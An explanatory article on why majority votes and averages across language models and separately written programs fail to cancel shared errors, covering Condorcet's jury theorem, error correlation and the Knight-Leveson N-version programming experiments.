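# Systematic and random errors in multi-model ensembles: why shared biases defeat voting

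## What does a vote among models remove, and what does it leave?

In artificial intelligence, an ensemble combines the outputs of several models, or several answers from one model, into a single output. Each model or sampled answer is called a member. The method of combining them is called the aggregation rule, and it is usually a vote. In a majority vote, an answer wins if more than half of the members give it. In a plurality vote, the most frequent answer wins, even if fewer than half of the members give it. For numerical answers, such as exam marks or estimates, people tend to use the average or the median (the middle value) instead.

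All of these rules assume that different advisers make different mistakes. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, only partly fit this assumption. Some of their mistakes change from one answer to the next, and a vote removes most of those. Other mistakes appear in nearly every model asked the same question, and a vote then returns the shared mistake as its answer.

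### Where developers and researchers use votes

A language model's output is partly random, so it can give different answers to the same question. In self-consistency, the user samples several lines of reasoning from one model and keeps the most common answer. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, calls this one of the simplest and most widely used ways to use computing power when a model answers. Developers also use it in safety testing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), one developer reported its results on multiple-choice questions about biological risk as "consensus@32", meaning that the most common of 32 answers counted as the model's answer.

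Researchers also use votes among models to grade other models' work. The models that do the grading are called judges. A judge may give higher marks to related models, so Google DeepMind (2024) had three models from three companies score the answers in its FACTS Grounding test. Recent panels also draw judges from several developers. *HandsOnAid* (2026), an evaluation of an offline first-aid assistant, used DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, and left out Google's Gemini because it belongs to the same family as Google's Gemma models. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark built on German public-law exams, has judges from three developers mark each essay and takes the median mark. This limits the effect of one unusually harsh or lenient judge, but it doesn't help if all three are too lenient. Organisations increasingly use fixed panels of models for fact checking and code review as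 well, according to *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026).

Some products show users the output of several models. Microsoft offers early-access customers a mode called Model Council, which runs one research question through a GPT model from OpenAI and a Claude model from Anthropic. It keeps both reports and adds a summary of where they agree and differ. A reader who puts more trust in the points on which both reports agree is applying a voting rule, even though nobody counts votes.

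### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for voting goes back to 1785, when the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet considered a group that decides by majority between two options, one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives his two assumptions in modern form. The first, competence, is that every voter has the same probability of being right, and that this probability is above one half. The second, independence, is that whether one voter is right carries no information about whether another is. Given both, the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (counting odd sizes only, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. The voters behave like tosses of a coin biased towards the truth, where a few tosses may mislead but the bias will almost certainly show over thousands.

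If three members are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the chance that all three are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. Exactly two can be right in three ways, each with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147, which adds 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. This rises to 83.7% with five members and 92.2% with eleven. The gain comes entirely from the members making mistakes on different questions, so that the wrong members are usually outnumbered.

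By the same arithmetic, voting lowers accuracy when members are wrong more often than right. If each member is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote is right 35.2% of the time with three members and 24.7% with eleven.

With more than two possible answers, the competence assumption can be weaker, because an answer can win a plurality with less than half the votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that is right only 30% of the time. In a hundred samples, about 30 answers will be right. If the other 70 are spread evenly over fourteen wrong answers, each of those gets about five votes, and the right answer wins. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) makes the same point about open-ended reasoning, where there are very many ways to go wrong. This depends on the wrong answers being spread out. If 40 of the 70 are the same, that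 answer wins. Wrong answers are not always spread out. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Independence is the harder assumption to satisfy, and a small real case illustrates how much of a vote's benefit can disappear without it. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) classified the speakers at city council meetings with one underlying model that received its input in three different ways. Alone, the three versions were right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time. If their errors had been independent, at least two of the three would have been right 94.3% of the time, more than seven percentage points above the best version. The actual majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, a gain of only one point. Only 24% to 30% of each version's errors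 were unique to it, and at least one other version shared the rest.

Voters who never communicate can still fail to be independent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to assume otherwise. Jurors who vote in secret have still heard the same witnesses, they reason with the same concepts, and they may have sat in the same hot and noisy room. These common causes usually push the votes in the same direction. If one juror gets the verdict wrong, that is some evidence that the testimony was misleading, so the others are more likely to have got it wrong too. Similarly, models that run on separate computers and exchange nothing are not independent if they learned from much the same text.

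Independence can be restored by holding the common causes fixed, which means considering only the votes on one question with its particular wording and evidence. Repeated answers from one model to one fixed prompt are then fully independent draws. However, the voters may no longer be competent in the sense Condorcet's theorem requires. A voter who is right on 70% of questions in general may still be more likely wrong than right on this one, in which case adding more such votes makes a wrong majority more likely.

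Voting can produce very different scores when members average 70% accuracy. If each member independently has a 70% chance of being right on every item, a majority vote of eleven members is expected to score 92.2%. If instead all members are right on the same 70 items out of a hundred and give the same wrong answer on the other 30, the vote scores 70% regardless of how many members there are. Real ensembles lie between these extremes.

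### Three parts of an error

Thermometers illustrate the difference. Suppose someone measures a tank of water at exactly 20 °C with cheap digital thermometers. The display flickers, so repeated readings of one thermometer typically scatter by about 0.9 degrees. Each thermometer also has its own fixed error, typically 0.6 degrees too high or too low. The factory calibrated the whole batch against a reference instrument that read two degrees too high.

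Averaging a hundred readings from one thermometer shrinks the flicker tenfold, to about 0.09 degrees, but leaves that thermometer's quirk and the shared two-degree error. Averaging four readings from each of 25 thermometers shrinks the flicker just as much and also partly cancels the quirks, leaving about 0.12 degrees of them. The average lands very close to 22 °C. A thousand thermometers from the same factory would bring it closer still to 22 °C, and an observer who judged by how well they agreed would grow surer of the wrong temperature. An instrument from a factory with a different reference would help, as would a bucket of melting ice, which is at 0 °C whatever any thermometer shows.

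An error made by a language model has the same three parts.

Random error varies from answer to answer when the same model faces the same item, and taking more samples from that model reduces it. Even the strongest current models have some. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions were chosen because some model had already failed them, so the failure rates are higher than in everyday use. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The questions come in families of four close variants, and when a model had to answer every variant correctly on four tries each, sixteen answers in all, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. None of the five got all sixteen answers in a family wrong. Much of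 the shortfall therefore comes from questions that a model answers correctly on one try and incorrectly on another, and a vote over several tries would correct most of these errors. It would not help where a model misses one of the variants every time.

A model-specific error is a mistake that one model repeats and other models do not share. Sampling the same model again does not remove the error, and the repetition makes the wrong answer look more certain. Adding other models can reduce the error because they can outvote the model that is wrong.

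Shared error is a mistake that most models make on the same item and in the same direction. Voting can't remove it, because more samples and more models of the same sort add more votes for the mistake. Shared error and model-specific error together make up systematic error, which persists when someone asks the same question again.

*Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) uses a similar division of error in a general model of panels of human or machine judges. Each judge's score is the true quality plus chance variation, which is drawn afresh each time, and a lasting bias, which is partly shared with the other judges. Averaging reduces the chance variation but leaves the shared bias unchanged. In one example, twelve judges have had such similar training that their biases correlate at 0.9. Averaging their scores cuts the chance variation to 0.29 of a single judge's, but reduces bias only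 as much as averaging about 1.1 independent judges would. The panel's scores are therefore much steadier than a single judge's but almost as far off. These figures are calculated from assumed values, not measured.

Arbuzov also distinguishes a bias common to all judges from one shared only by the judges in a particular ensemble. This matters when choosing models. If an ensemble contains only one model family, meaning models from a single developer or built on a single base model, a mistake peculiar to that family acts like a shared error, and adding more models from the family doesn't remove it. In a mixed ensemble, models from other families can outvote it.

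A single wrong answer doesn't show whether the error is random or systematic. Asking the same model repeatedly shows whether the mistake persists, and asking other models shows whether they make it too. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, did this with numerical estimates and found that the models shared much of their persistent error.

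### Why only the wrong answers count

Good models agree often, and most of that agreement is harmless because they are right about the same thing. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) write in *Consensus is Not Verification* that the independence that voting needs "concerns error events, not raw agreement".

If three models each answer 95 of 100 questions correctly and their mistakes fall on different questions, any two models agree on 90 questions, and a majority vote gets all 100 right because at least two models are right on every question. If all three make the same five mistakes, any two agree on all 100 questions, and the vote gets 95 right, the same as each model alone. Agreement is high in both cases, but whether the vote corrects any mistakes depends on where they fall.

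When all the models are wrong on an item, a divided vote gives at least some warning, but a unanimous one gives none. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 items. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and the most common label among 100 human annotators counted as correct. All nine models were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. They gave the same wrong label on 29 of the 51 items and split between the two wrong labels on the other 22. A third of the 1,000 items came from those on which the annotators disagreed most, so the answer key is open to doubt on some of them.

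The 290 cases of agreement on the right label did no harm, but someone who has the nine votes and no answer key cannot tell them from the 29 cases of agreement on a wrong label. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that a unanimous vote by a panel of any size looks the same whether all its members are right or all are wrong.

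## Why does shared error put a limit on voting?

Members that never communicate can still be wrong together because some items are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out the mathematics of this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They studied software for critical uses such as flight control, where engineers hoped to gain reliability by having separate teams write the same program, running every version and taking a majority vote. The argument also applies to language models because it requires only a pool of possible members and a pool of items.

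### Why separately built members fail together

The central quantity is the item error rate, θ(x), which is the probability that a member drawn at random is wrong on item x. If the ensemble consists of repeated answers from one model, θ(x) is how often that model gets x wrong. If the ensemble mixes models, θ(x) is an average of their error rates on x. Suppose one model gets an item wrong 90% of the time and four others each get it wrong 20% of the time. Then θ is 0.9 for an ensemble of answers from the first model and 0.34 for an ensemble that draws equally on all five.

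Now pick an item at random and put it to two members, each drawn without regard to the other. On a given item x, each is wrong with probability θ(x), and learning how the first one answered would not change the odds for the second. Both are therefore wrong with probability θ(x)². Averaging this over all items gives E[θ²], where E stands for the mean over items. The variance of θ measures how much difficulty differs between items, and it equals E[θ²] − (E[θ])². So

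P(both wrong) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

Treating the errors as independent and multiplying the average error rates gives (E[θ])². The variance is the excess over that product. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if all items are equally hard.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the point with two coins tossed under one of two equally likely conditions. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under the first condition and 0.6 under the second, so each lands tails half the time overall. But both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 that independence would give, even though neither coin affects the other.

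Larger differences in difficulty have a larger effect. Let θ be 0.1 on 90% of items and 0.8 on the other 10%. One member is then wrong 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 17% of the time. If failures were independent, two members would both be wrong on 2.9% of items, but the true figure is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.64 = 7.3%. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, give the same result in a form that is easier to interpret. Once one member has failed, the chance that a second fails on the same item is E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ]. Here that is 43%, up from 17%. The chance rises because the first failure is evidence that the item is hard, since nearly half of a member's failures happen on the hardest tenth of items.

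The independence assumption can be even further off when members are very reliable. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, construct a case in which 99% of inputs cause no failures and nearly all failures come from a few inputs that most versions of the program mishandle. A version drawn at random fails 0.58% of the time. Two versions fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times the 0.0034% expected if they failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee likewise warn against reading a low error rate as a sign of independence, since the departure from independence depends on how much the error rate varies between items. In one of their calculations, with assumed figures, a single version fails about twice in 10,000 runs. A majority vote of five versions cuts this rate roughly a hundredfold, but would cut it more than a hundred thousandfold if failures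 were independent. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes seventeen versions, instead of the five that would be enough under independence.

These figures are all averages over the members that could have been drawn. Two particular models, like two particular programs, may fail on entirely separate items even when θ varies a great deal. The formula gives a reason to expect joint failures before seeing any data, but it doesn't replace measuring the ensemble in use.

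### Members built by different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's two members come from the same pool, so what is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, drop that assumption. They let the members come from two different methods, A and B, each with its own item error rate. In software, the methods might differ in programming language or in the way the teams test their code. For language models, the closest counterpart is two model families. The probability that a member of each kind fails on the same random item is

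P(both wrong) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if items that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, so the pair can do as well as independent members or better.

In this example, both methods have the profile used above, with θ of 0.8 on a tenth of the items and 0.1 on the rest. If the same tenth is hard for both, the two members fail together on 7.3% of items, as before. If the two sets of hard items overlap only as much as chance would produce, on 1% of all items, the covariance is zero and joint failures fall to 2.9%. If the hard sets don't overlap at all, joint failures fall to 2.4%, which is lower than if the members failed independently.

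It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the data from Knight and Leveson's experiment with separately written programs. They found a negative one in a second data set, but Littlewood and colleagues describe that data set as rather contrived and add that nobody could currently justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Even without that assumption, if the two methods are equally reliable and differ at all in which cases are hard for them, a mixed pair can be expected to fail together less often than two members from a single pool. If B is much less reliable than A, however, pairing A with B can be worse than using A twice.

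Even this weaker conclusion applies only when the whole group fails together, not to majority votes. Suppose a set of yes-or-no questions includes three separate blocks, each with 10% of the questions. Method A always fails on the first and second blocks, B on the second and third, and C on the first and third, so each method is wrong on 20% of the questions. Three members built by method A would make identical mistakes, and their vote would also be wrong on 20%. A vote with one member from each method is wrong on 30%. The total number of wrong answers is the same in both groups, but the mixed group spreads them over all three blocks, with two wrong answers on each question, which is enough for a majority. Littlewood and Miller accordingly found no simple rule for the best mix when two of three versions must be right.

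### Where a growing majority vote ends up

Votes on a single item are independent of one another, so for questions with two possible answers, Condorcet's reasoning applies to each item separately. As members are added without limit, the majority becomes almost certain to be right on items where θ(x) is below one half, and almost certain to be wrong where it is above. The error rate of the vote therefore approaches the share of items with θ(x) above one half, plus half the share with θ(x) exactly at one half, where the vote remains a coin toss.

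This limit makes the distinction between random and systematic error precise. Voting removes a member's wrong answers on items it usually gets right, but also its right answers on items it usually gets wrong. The error is model-specific on the item where θ is 0.9 for one model and 0.34 for a mix of five. It would be shared if θ were also above one half for the mix.

In the example with θ of 0.1 on 90% of items and 0.8 on 10%, the limit is 10%. If five members each had a 17% error rate and erred independently, their majority would be wrong 3.7% of the time. The actual rate is 10.2%, because three or more of the five are wrong on 0.86% of the easy items and 94.2% of the hard ones (0.9 × 0.86% + 0.1 × 94.2%). Five votes therefore give nearly all the benefit that voting can bring on these items.

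The error rate approaches 10% as the number of votes grows, but it dips to 9.9% with seven to eleven votes before climbing back. At nine votes, the easy items are almost always right, and correct votes still form a majority by chance on about 2% of the hard items. Adding more votes makes these chance majorities rarer. Eckhardt and Lee give a similar case in which seven versions do better than any larger number, as well as cases in which voting increases the error rate. If θ is 0.6 on a tenth of the items and zero elsewhere, one member errs 6% of the time, a vote of three errs 6.5% of the time, and a very large vote errs 10% of the time.

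An average error rate below one half is thus not enough to guarantee that a vote helps. Eckhardt and Lee prove that a vote does at least as well as a single member if every band of error rates above one half contains no more items than the matching band the same distance below. This condition holds whenever no item's error rate exceeds one half, but it can also hold when some do.

Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, shows how little the accuracy of a single answer reveals about all this. He constructs five sets of items on which one answer is right 75% of the time:

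- If a member is always right on three quarters of the items and always wrong on the rest, voting changes nothing.
- If a member is right a quarter of the time on one third of the items and always right on the others, accuracy falls quickly to 66.7%.
- If a member is right 40% of the time on three items in ten and 90% of the time on the others, accuracy rises until the fifth vote and then sinks to 70%.
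- A mixture of three kinds of item produces the reverse pattern, a dip followed by a rise to 79.2%.
- If a member is right 51% of the time on about half the items and always right on the others, accuracy rises towards 100%, but it has reached only about 79% after 101 votes.

How quickly voting settles an item depends on how far θ, the chance that a member gets the item right, is from one half. Liu uses a standard bound, under which the chance that a majority of M votes goes against the more likely answer is at most e raised to the power −2M(θ − ½)². Items with θ near 0 or 1 settle after a handful of votes. If members are right 51% of the time on an item, about 13,500 votes are needed for the majority to be right 99% of the time. So when accuracy stops rising after twenty or thirty votes, the remaining errors may be permanent or may just be disappearing very slowly.

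### The effective number of votes

Researchers often sum up shared error in one number, the error correlation ρ. It compares how often two members are wrong together with how often independent members would be, on a scale from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. In Eckhardt and Lee's model the excess of joint failures is Var(θ), and the largest value that this could take for a given average error rate is E[θ](1 − E[θ]). The correlation is the ratio of the two:

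ρ = Var(θ) / (E[θ](1 − E[θ])).

Suppose the probability θ that a model gets an item wrong is 0.1 on 90% of items and 0.8 on the other 10%. The mean error rate is then 0.17 and Var(θ) is 0.0441, so the correlation ρ between two models' errors is 0.0441 / (0.17 × 0.83), or about 0.31.

The correlation leads to an effective number of votes, which Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, derives by comparing variances. Score each member 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let v be the variance of one such score. The share of wrong votes among n members is the average of their scores. Its variance has n terms of size v, one for each member, and n(n − 1) terms of size ρv, one for each ordered pair of members. The sum is divided by n², which leaves v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For independent members the variance would be v divided by their number. The number of independent members whose vote share would vary equally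 is therefore

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ. Aksu notes that with ρ at 0.1, a committee of a thousand is worth about ten independent voters by this measure. The formula also gives the 1.1 independent judges in Arbuzov's example. In the example with two levels of difficulty, five members count as about 2.2 independent voters, and the count approaches 3.2 as more members are added.

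The derivation supports only a claim about how widely the share of wrong votes varies from one item to the next. It does not show that five models are as accurate as two. When the final output is an average, such as a mean exam mark, this spread is close to what matters, because the variance of the average is part of its error. A majority vote depends instead on whether the share of wrong votes is above one half, so shares of 0.55 and 0.8 produce the same wrong answer.

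### The same correlation with a different outcome

A second set of items makes the difference concrete. Let θ be about 0.43 on 39.6% of items and zero on all others. One member is again wrong 17% of the time. Two members are again wrong together on 7.3% of items, so ρ is again 0.31 and n_eff is the same for every size of ensemble. But θ is nowhere above one half, so the vote's error rate now falls towards zero. These are the error rates of a majority vote in the two cases, with independent members for comparison:

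| Votes | Independent errors | θ is 0.1 on 90% of items, 0.8 on 10% | θ is 0.43 on 39.6% of items, 0 on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.0% | 17.0% | 17.0% |
| 3 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 15.6% |
| 5 | 3.7% | 10.2% | 14.6% |
| 11 | 0.5% | 9.9% | 12.5% |
| 101 | below 0.1% | 10.0% | 3.0% |
| Limit | 0% | 10% | 0% |

Voting on the second set gives worse results than voting on the first until the ensemble reaches about 23 votes. Beyond that, the second set does better because it has no permanent error. Someone who took n_eff literally would expect a very large ensemble from either set to match about three independent members, with an error rate a little below 7.7%. The first set's error rate never gets that low, and the second's falls well below it.

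The correlation ρ depends only on the mean of θ and the mean of its square. Many distributions of difficulty share those two numbers but can differ in how many items have θ above one half. In a companion paper, *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026), Liu shows that two graded answers per item are enough to calculate the mean and the correlation, but only put bounds on the accuracy of larger votes. Liu proves that, in general, an evaluator needs as many graded answers per item as there are votes to determine the accuracy of a vote of that size, and that no fixed number of answers is enough to determine the limit.

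Some researchers calculate a limit from the correlation, which requires assuming a shape for the distribution. Aksu considers a common choice, in which a shared factor that follows a bell curve makes every item harder or easier for all members at once. Under that assumption, some items always have an error rate above one half, so any positive correlation implies some permanent error. The second set of items has the same correlation as the first but no permanent error, so this implication depends on the assumed distribution. Pairwise correlation is a good warning that votes are worth less than their number suggests, but it doesn't show whether voting works.

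### When every member is wrong

A vote can fail even when some members have the right answer. A better rule might pick them out, for example by giving more weight to members with a good record or by sending each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. But any rule that outputs one of the members' answers will be wrong when all of those answers are wrong. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed 1 − β, where β, the all-wrong rate, is the share of items on which every member is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) states this limit and credits the idea to Ludmila Kuncheva's earlier work on combining classifiers, in which an imaginary "oracle" always picks a right answer if there is one.

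Shared error also limits how much an ensemble can gain over its best member. If the best member is right on 90% of items and all the members are wrong on 4%, a perfect choice among their answers would score 96%, so no voting or selection rule can add more than six percentage points. Kohli's nine models were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, so no such rule could have scored above 94.9%.

Votes usually fall well short of this ceiling. With five members and θ of 0.1 on 90% of items and 0.8 on 10%, all five are wrong on 3.3% of items, while the majority is wrong on 10.2%. With eleven members, all are wrong on only 0.9%, but the majority's error rate barely changes. Adding members makes it more likely that at least one has the right answer, but hardly more likely that this answer wins. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) measured the gap on 150 questions put to three models, sampling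 16 responses per model for each question. The most common answer was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one of the 16 responses was right in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was present 43% of the time, and a perfect selection rule could have corrected only those cases.

The ceiling doesn't apply to rules that can produce an answer no member gave. For example, the mean of two wrong estimates, 90 and 110, is right if the true value is 100. Similarly, a model that reads several wrong solutions can write a correct one, but it can also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

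Whether β, the chance that all members fail, shrinks as an ensemble grows depends on whether each member has some chance of being right on the hard items. If that chance is 20%, as in the running example, β falls towards zero. Chen describes a case in which every member gets a fixed share of items wrong and errors on the other items are independent. Suppose that this share is 5% and that each member errs on 10% of the other items. Then β is 5.1% with three members and 5.0% with ten or more. Chen measured a β of 5.2% for 67 models on a set of competition mathematics problems.

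For three or more members, pairwise correlation also does not determine β, the share of questions that every member gets wrong. Chen proves this in general, and a small example shows why. Suppose three members are each wrong on half of all yes-or-no questions, and any two are wrong together on exactly a quarter, so every pairwise correlation is zero. In one such ensemble, nobody is wrong on a quarter of the questions, and a different pair is wrong on each of the other three quarters. Then β is zero, and the majority is wrong 75% of the time. In another, all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions, and a different single member is wrong on each of the other three quarters. Then β is 25%, and the majority is also wrong 25% of the time. The first ensemble has the higher ceiling but a much less accurate vote, so an evaluator has to measure the all-wrong rate and the vote's accuracy separately.

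### Scattered and concentrated wrong answers

When a question has more than two possible answers, a plurality vote also depends on how widely the wrong votes are spread. Suppose ten members answer an open question and four are right. If the other six give six different wrong answers, the right answer wins by four votes to one. If the six split evenly between two wrong answers, the right answer still wins, by four to three. If five or six of them agree on one wrong answer, that answer wins. Four members are right in every case, so neither the members' accuracy nor the all-wrong rate can explain the difference.

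*Which Answers Agree?* (2026) proves that, for any given number of right answers, a plurality vote does worst when all the wrong answers coincide and best when each one is different. For example, if four of ten answers are right and an evaluator draws three at random to vote, breaking ties by chance, the right answer wins a third of the time when the six wrong answers are identical and half the time when they are all different.

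Liu considers a vote among three options in which each member has a probability between one third and one half of being right. The right answer loses almost every large vote if all the wrong answers fall on one option, but wins almost every one if they split evenly. With more than two options, the permanent errors of a plurality vote are therefore the items on which some wrong answer is more popular than the right one. An evaluator can't count these items without recording which wrong answers the members gave.

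## What happened when separately written programs and climate models were tested?

Long before language models existed, software engineers took votes among programs that different teams had written to the same specification, and climate scientists averaged models from different research centres. Researchers in both fields eventually measured how much errors overlapped among the programs and among the models.

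### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers call a vote among separately written programs N-version programming. Some systems used just two versions and treated a disagreement as a warning. By the mid-1980s, the Swedish state railways controlled traffic around Gothenburg this way, and the signals turned red whenever the two programs disagreed. Some engineers argued that each version could be tested less, because the others would outvote its mistakes.

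The best-known test of this reasoning came in 1986, when Knight and Leveson published *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions of a program, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen. The program had to decide whether a hypothetical anti-missile system should launch an interceptor, by checking radar points against fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether the points fit inside a circle of a given radius.

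The students could use any reference book but were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Before entering the experiment, each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that the screening wouldn't remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs. A version failed a test if any of its 241 output values differed from those of a reference program, which had already gone through several million test cases in an earlier project.

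Most versions were very reliable. Six never failed, the average version failed on 702 of the million tests, and the worst failed on 9,656. But on 1,255 tests, two or more versions failed together:

| Versions failing on the same test | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Knight and Leveson used each version's own failure rate to calculate how often two or more versions would fail on the same test if their failures were independent. They multiplied the versions' chances of success to get the probability that none fails, added the probability that exactly one fails, and subtracted the sum from 1. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a blog post from 2026, this comes to about 127 joint failures in a million tests, with a standard deviation of about 11. The actual count was about 100 standard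 deviations higher, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

The three thousand miles between the two universities did not visibly reduce shared failures. One Virginia version failed on 323 tests, and one Irvine version failed on all 323 as well. That Irvine version failed only 936 times in total, so if the two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same test.

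Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs. Some were ordinary slips, such as typing y[i] for y[j]. The faults that several programmers shared tended to be subtler. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer allowed for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot about 180 degrees. This mistake made one version fail 231 tests and another fail 37, and the first version also failed all 37 of those.

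Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures to their causes. In some cases the programmers had made equivalent logical errors. In others the errors looked unrelated, yet the versions failed on the same inputs because certain special cases caused trouble in several parts of the solution. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this pattern when some inputs are harder than others.

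### The dispute over the method

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that Knight and Leveson's experiment hadn't tested the real method. They said that the student programmers had followed no prescribed development process, that 200 tests were too few to screen the programs, and that the task was too small to leave much room for different solutions. They also pointed to their own experiment, in which six teams wrote flight-control software in six languages. Of the 82 faults found before the programs were accepted, only one pair was identical.

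In 1990, Knight and Leveson responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They mainly argued that the UCLA group had counted identical faults, whereas a vote depends on whether failures coincide. Different faults can cause failures on the same input, and the UCLA group had not published a test of whether failures were independent. The 64-page UCLA specification also prescribed algorithms in detail, which left the teams less room to differ than the short document from 1986. Knight and Leveson also cited a NASA experiment with 20 versions from four universities, which used a development method close to the one the critics recommended. Its failures were not independent either.

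A former student of Avizienis objected to the definition of failure, arguing that a vote gives a wrong result only if a majority of versions make a similar mistake, and that three versions with three different wrong outputs produce no decision rather than a wrong one. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which gives no output when it should has also failed. Which definition is right depends on the application, because a railway can stop its trains when the programs disagree, while a flight controller has to keep working.

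The critics' stronger argument was that the result might not carry over to other tasks, which the original paper had conceded. In *Review of Software Design Diversity*, Bishop (1995) identified a feature of the anti-missile task that may make it something of a worst case. The program contains many "or" steps, whose output is true if at least one of several inputs is true. A wrong input affects the output only when all the other inputs are false. Since every version receives the same data, hidden errors become visible on the same tests, even if the errors are independent. If the correct output is false on 1% of tests, two versions will fail together about a hundred times as often as independence predicts.

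Bishop also reports better results from a later flight-control experiment with stricter rules and more testing. After the first round of acceptance tests, seven of the twelve versions had no known faults, and a vote of three failed about one-thirteenth as often as a single version. After the second round, eleven had no known faults, so any three versions included a correct majority. Most of this improvement came from better individual programs with fewer shared faults.

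### How much the vote still gained

Voting still helped even though the versions' failures were correlated. The 1986 counts imply that a vote among three randomly chosen versions would fail on about 37 of the million tests, compared with 702 for a single version, a reduction of about 95%. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about one test.

No test caused more than eight of the 27 versions to fail. The item error rate θ(x) therefore never exceeded one half in this pool of programs, and a majority vote of all 27 would have corrected every error the experiment could detect. However, few projects can pay for 27 versions. The experiment would also have missed any mistake shared by all 27 and the reference program, though Knight and Leveson thought this very unlikely.

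The gain from any particular set of three versions is much less certain than the average gain. Littlewood and colleagues note that some sets of three from this experiment were considerably less reliable than some single versions. Still, in every controlled experiment they knew of, multi-version systems were more reliable on average than single versions. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, concluded that using several versions was also worth the cost in the long run, especially where failure is expensive.

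Airbus used separately written programs in the A320 family, but Boeing decided against them for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. Boeing valued that communication as a protection against mistakes in the requirements.

When lives depend on a system, engineers need to know how often the whole system will fail, not only that voting helps on average. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider three versions that each fail once in a million runs, in a system that runs once a second. If failures are independent, a majority vote has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Without that assumption, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100. Only testing could narrow the range, and the tests would take far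 too long. A single copy of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed.

### Programs written by language models

Language models have made extra versions easier to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to coding agents, systems that let a language model write, run and correct code. They combined five agent products with 23 models and had each combination write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 screening tests and were then run on a million more.

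Twenty-seven of the 48 versions never failed. The other 21 often failed together: two or more were wrong on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if versions failed independently. The thirteen Pascal versions alone had 419 joint failures, against an expected 2.7, and the Python and Rust groups also had 419 each. One geometric mistake caused most of these failures. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but the smallest circle that contains them can be much smaller, for example when the points form a long, flat triangle. This mistake often remained when the programming language or the agent changed.

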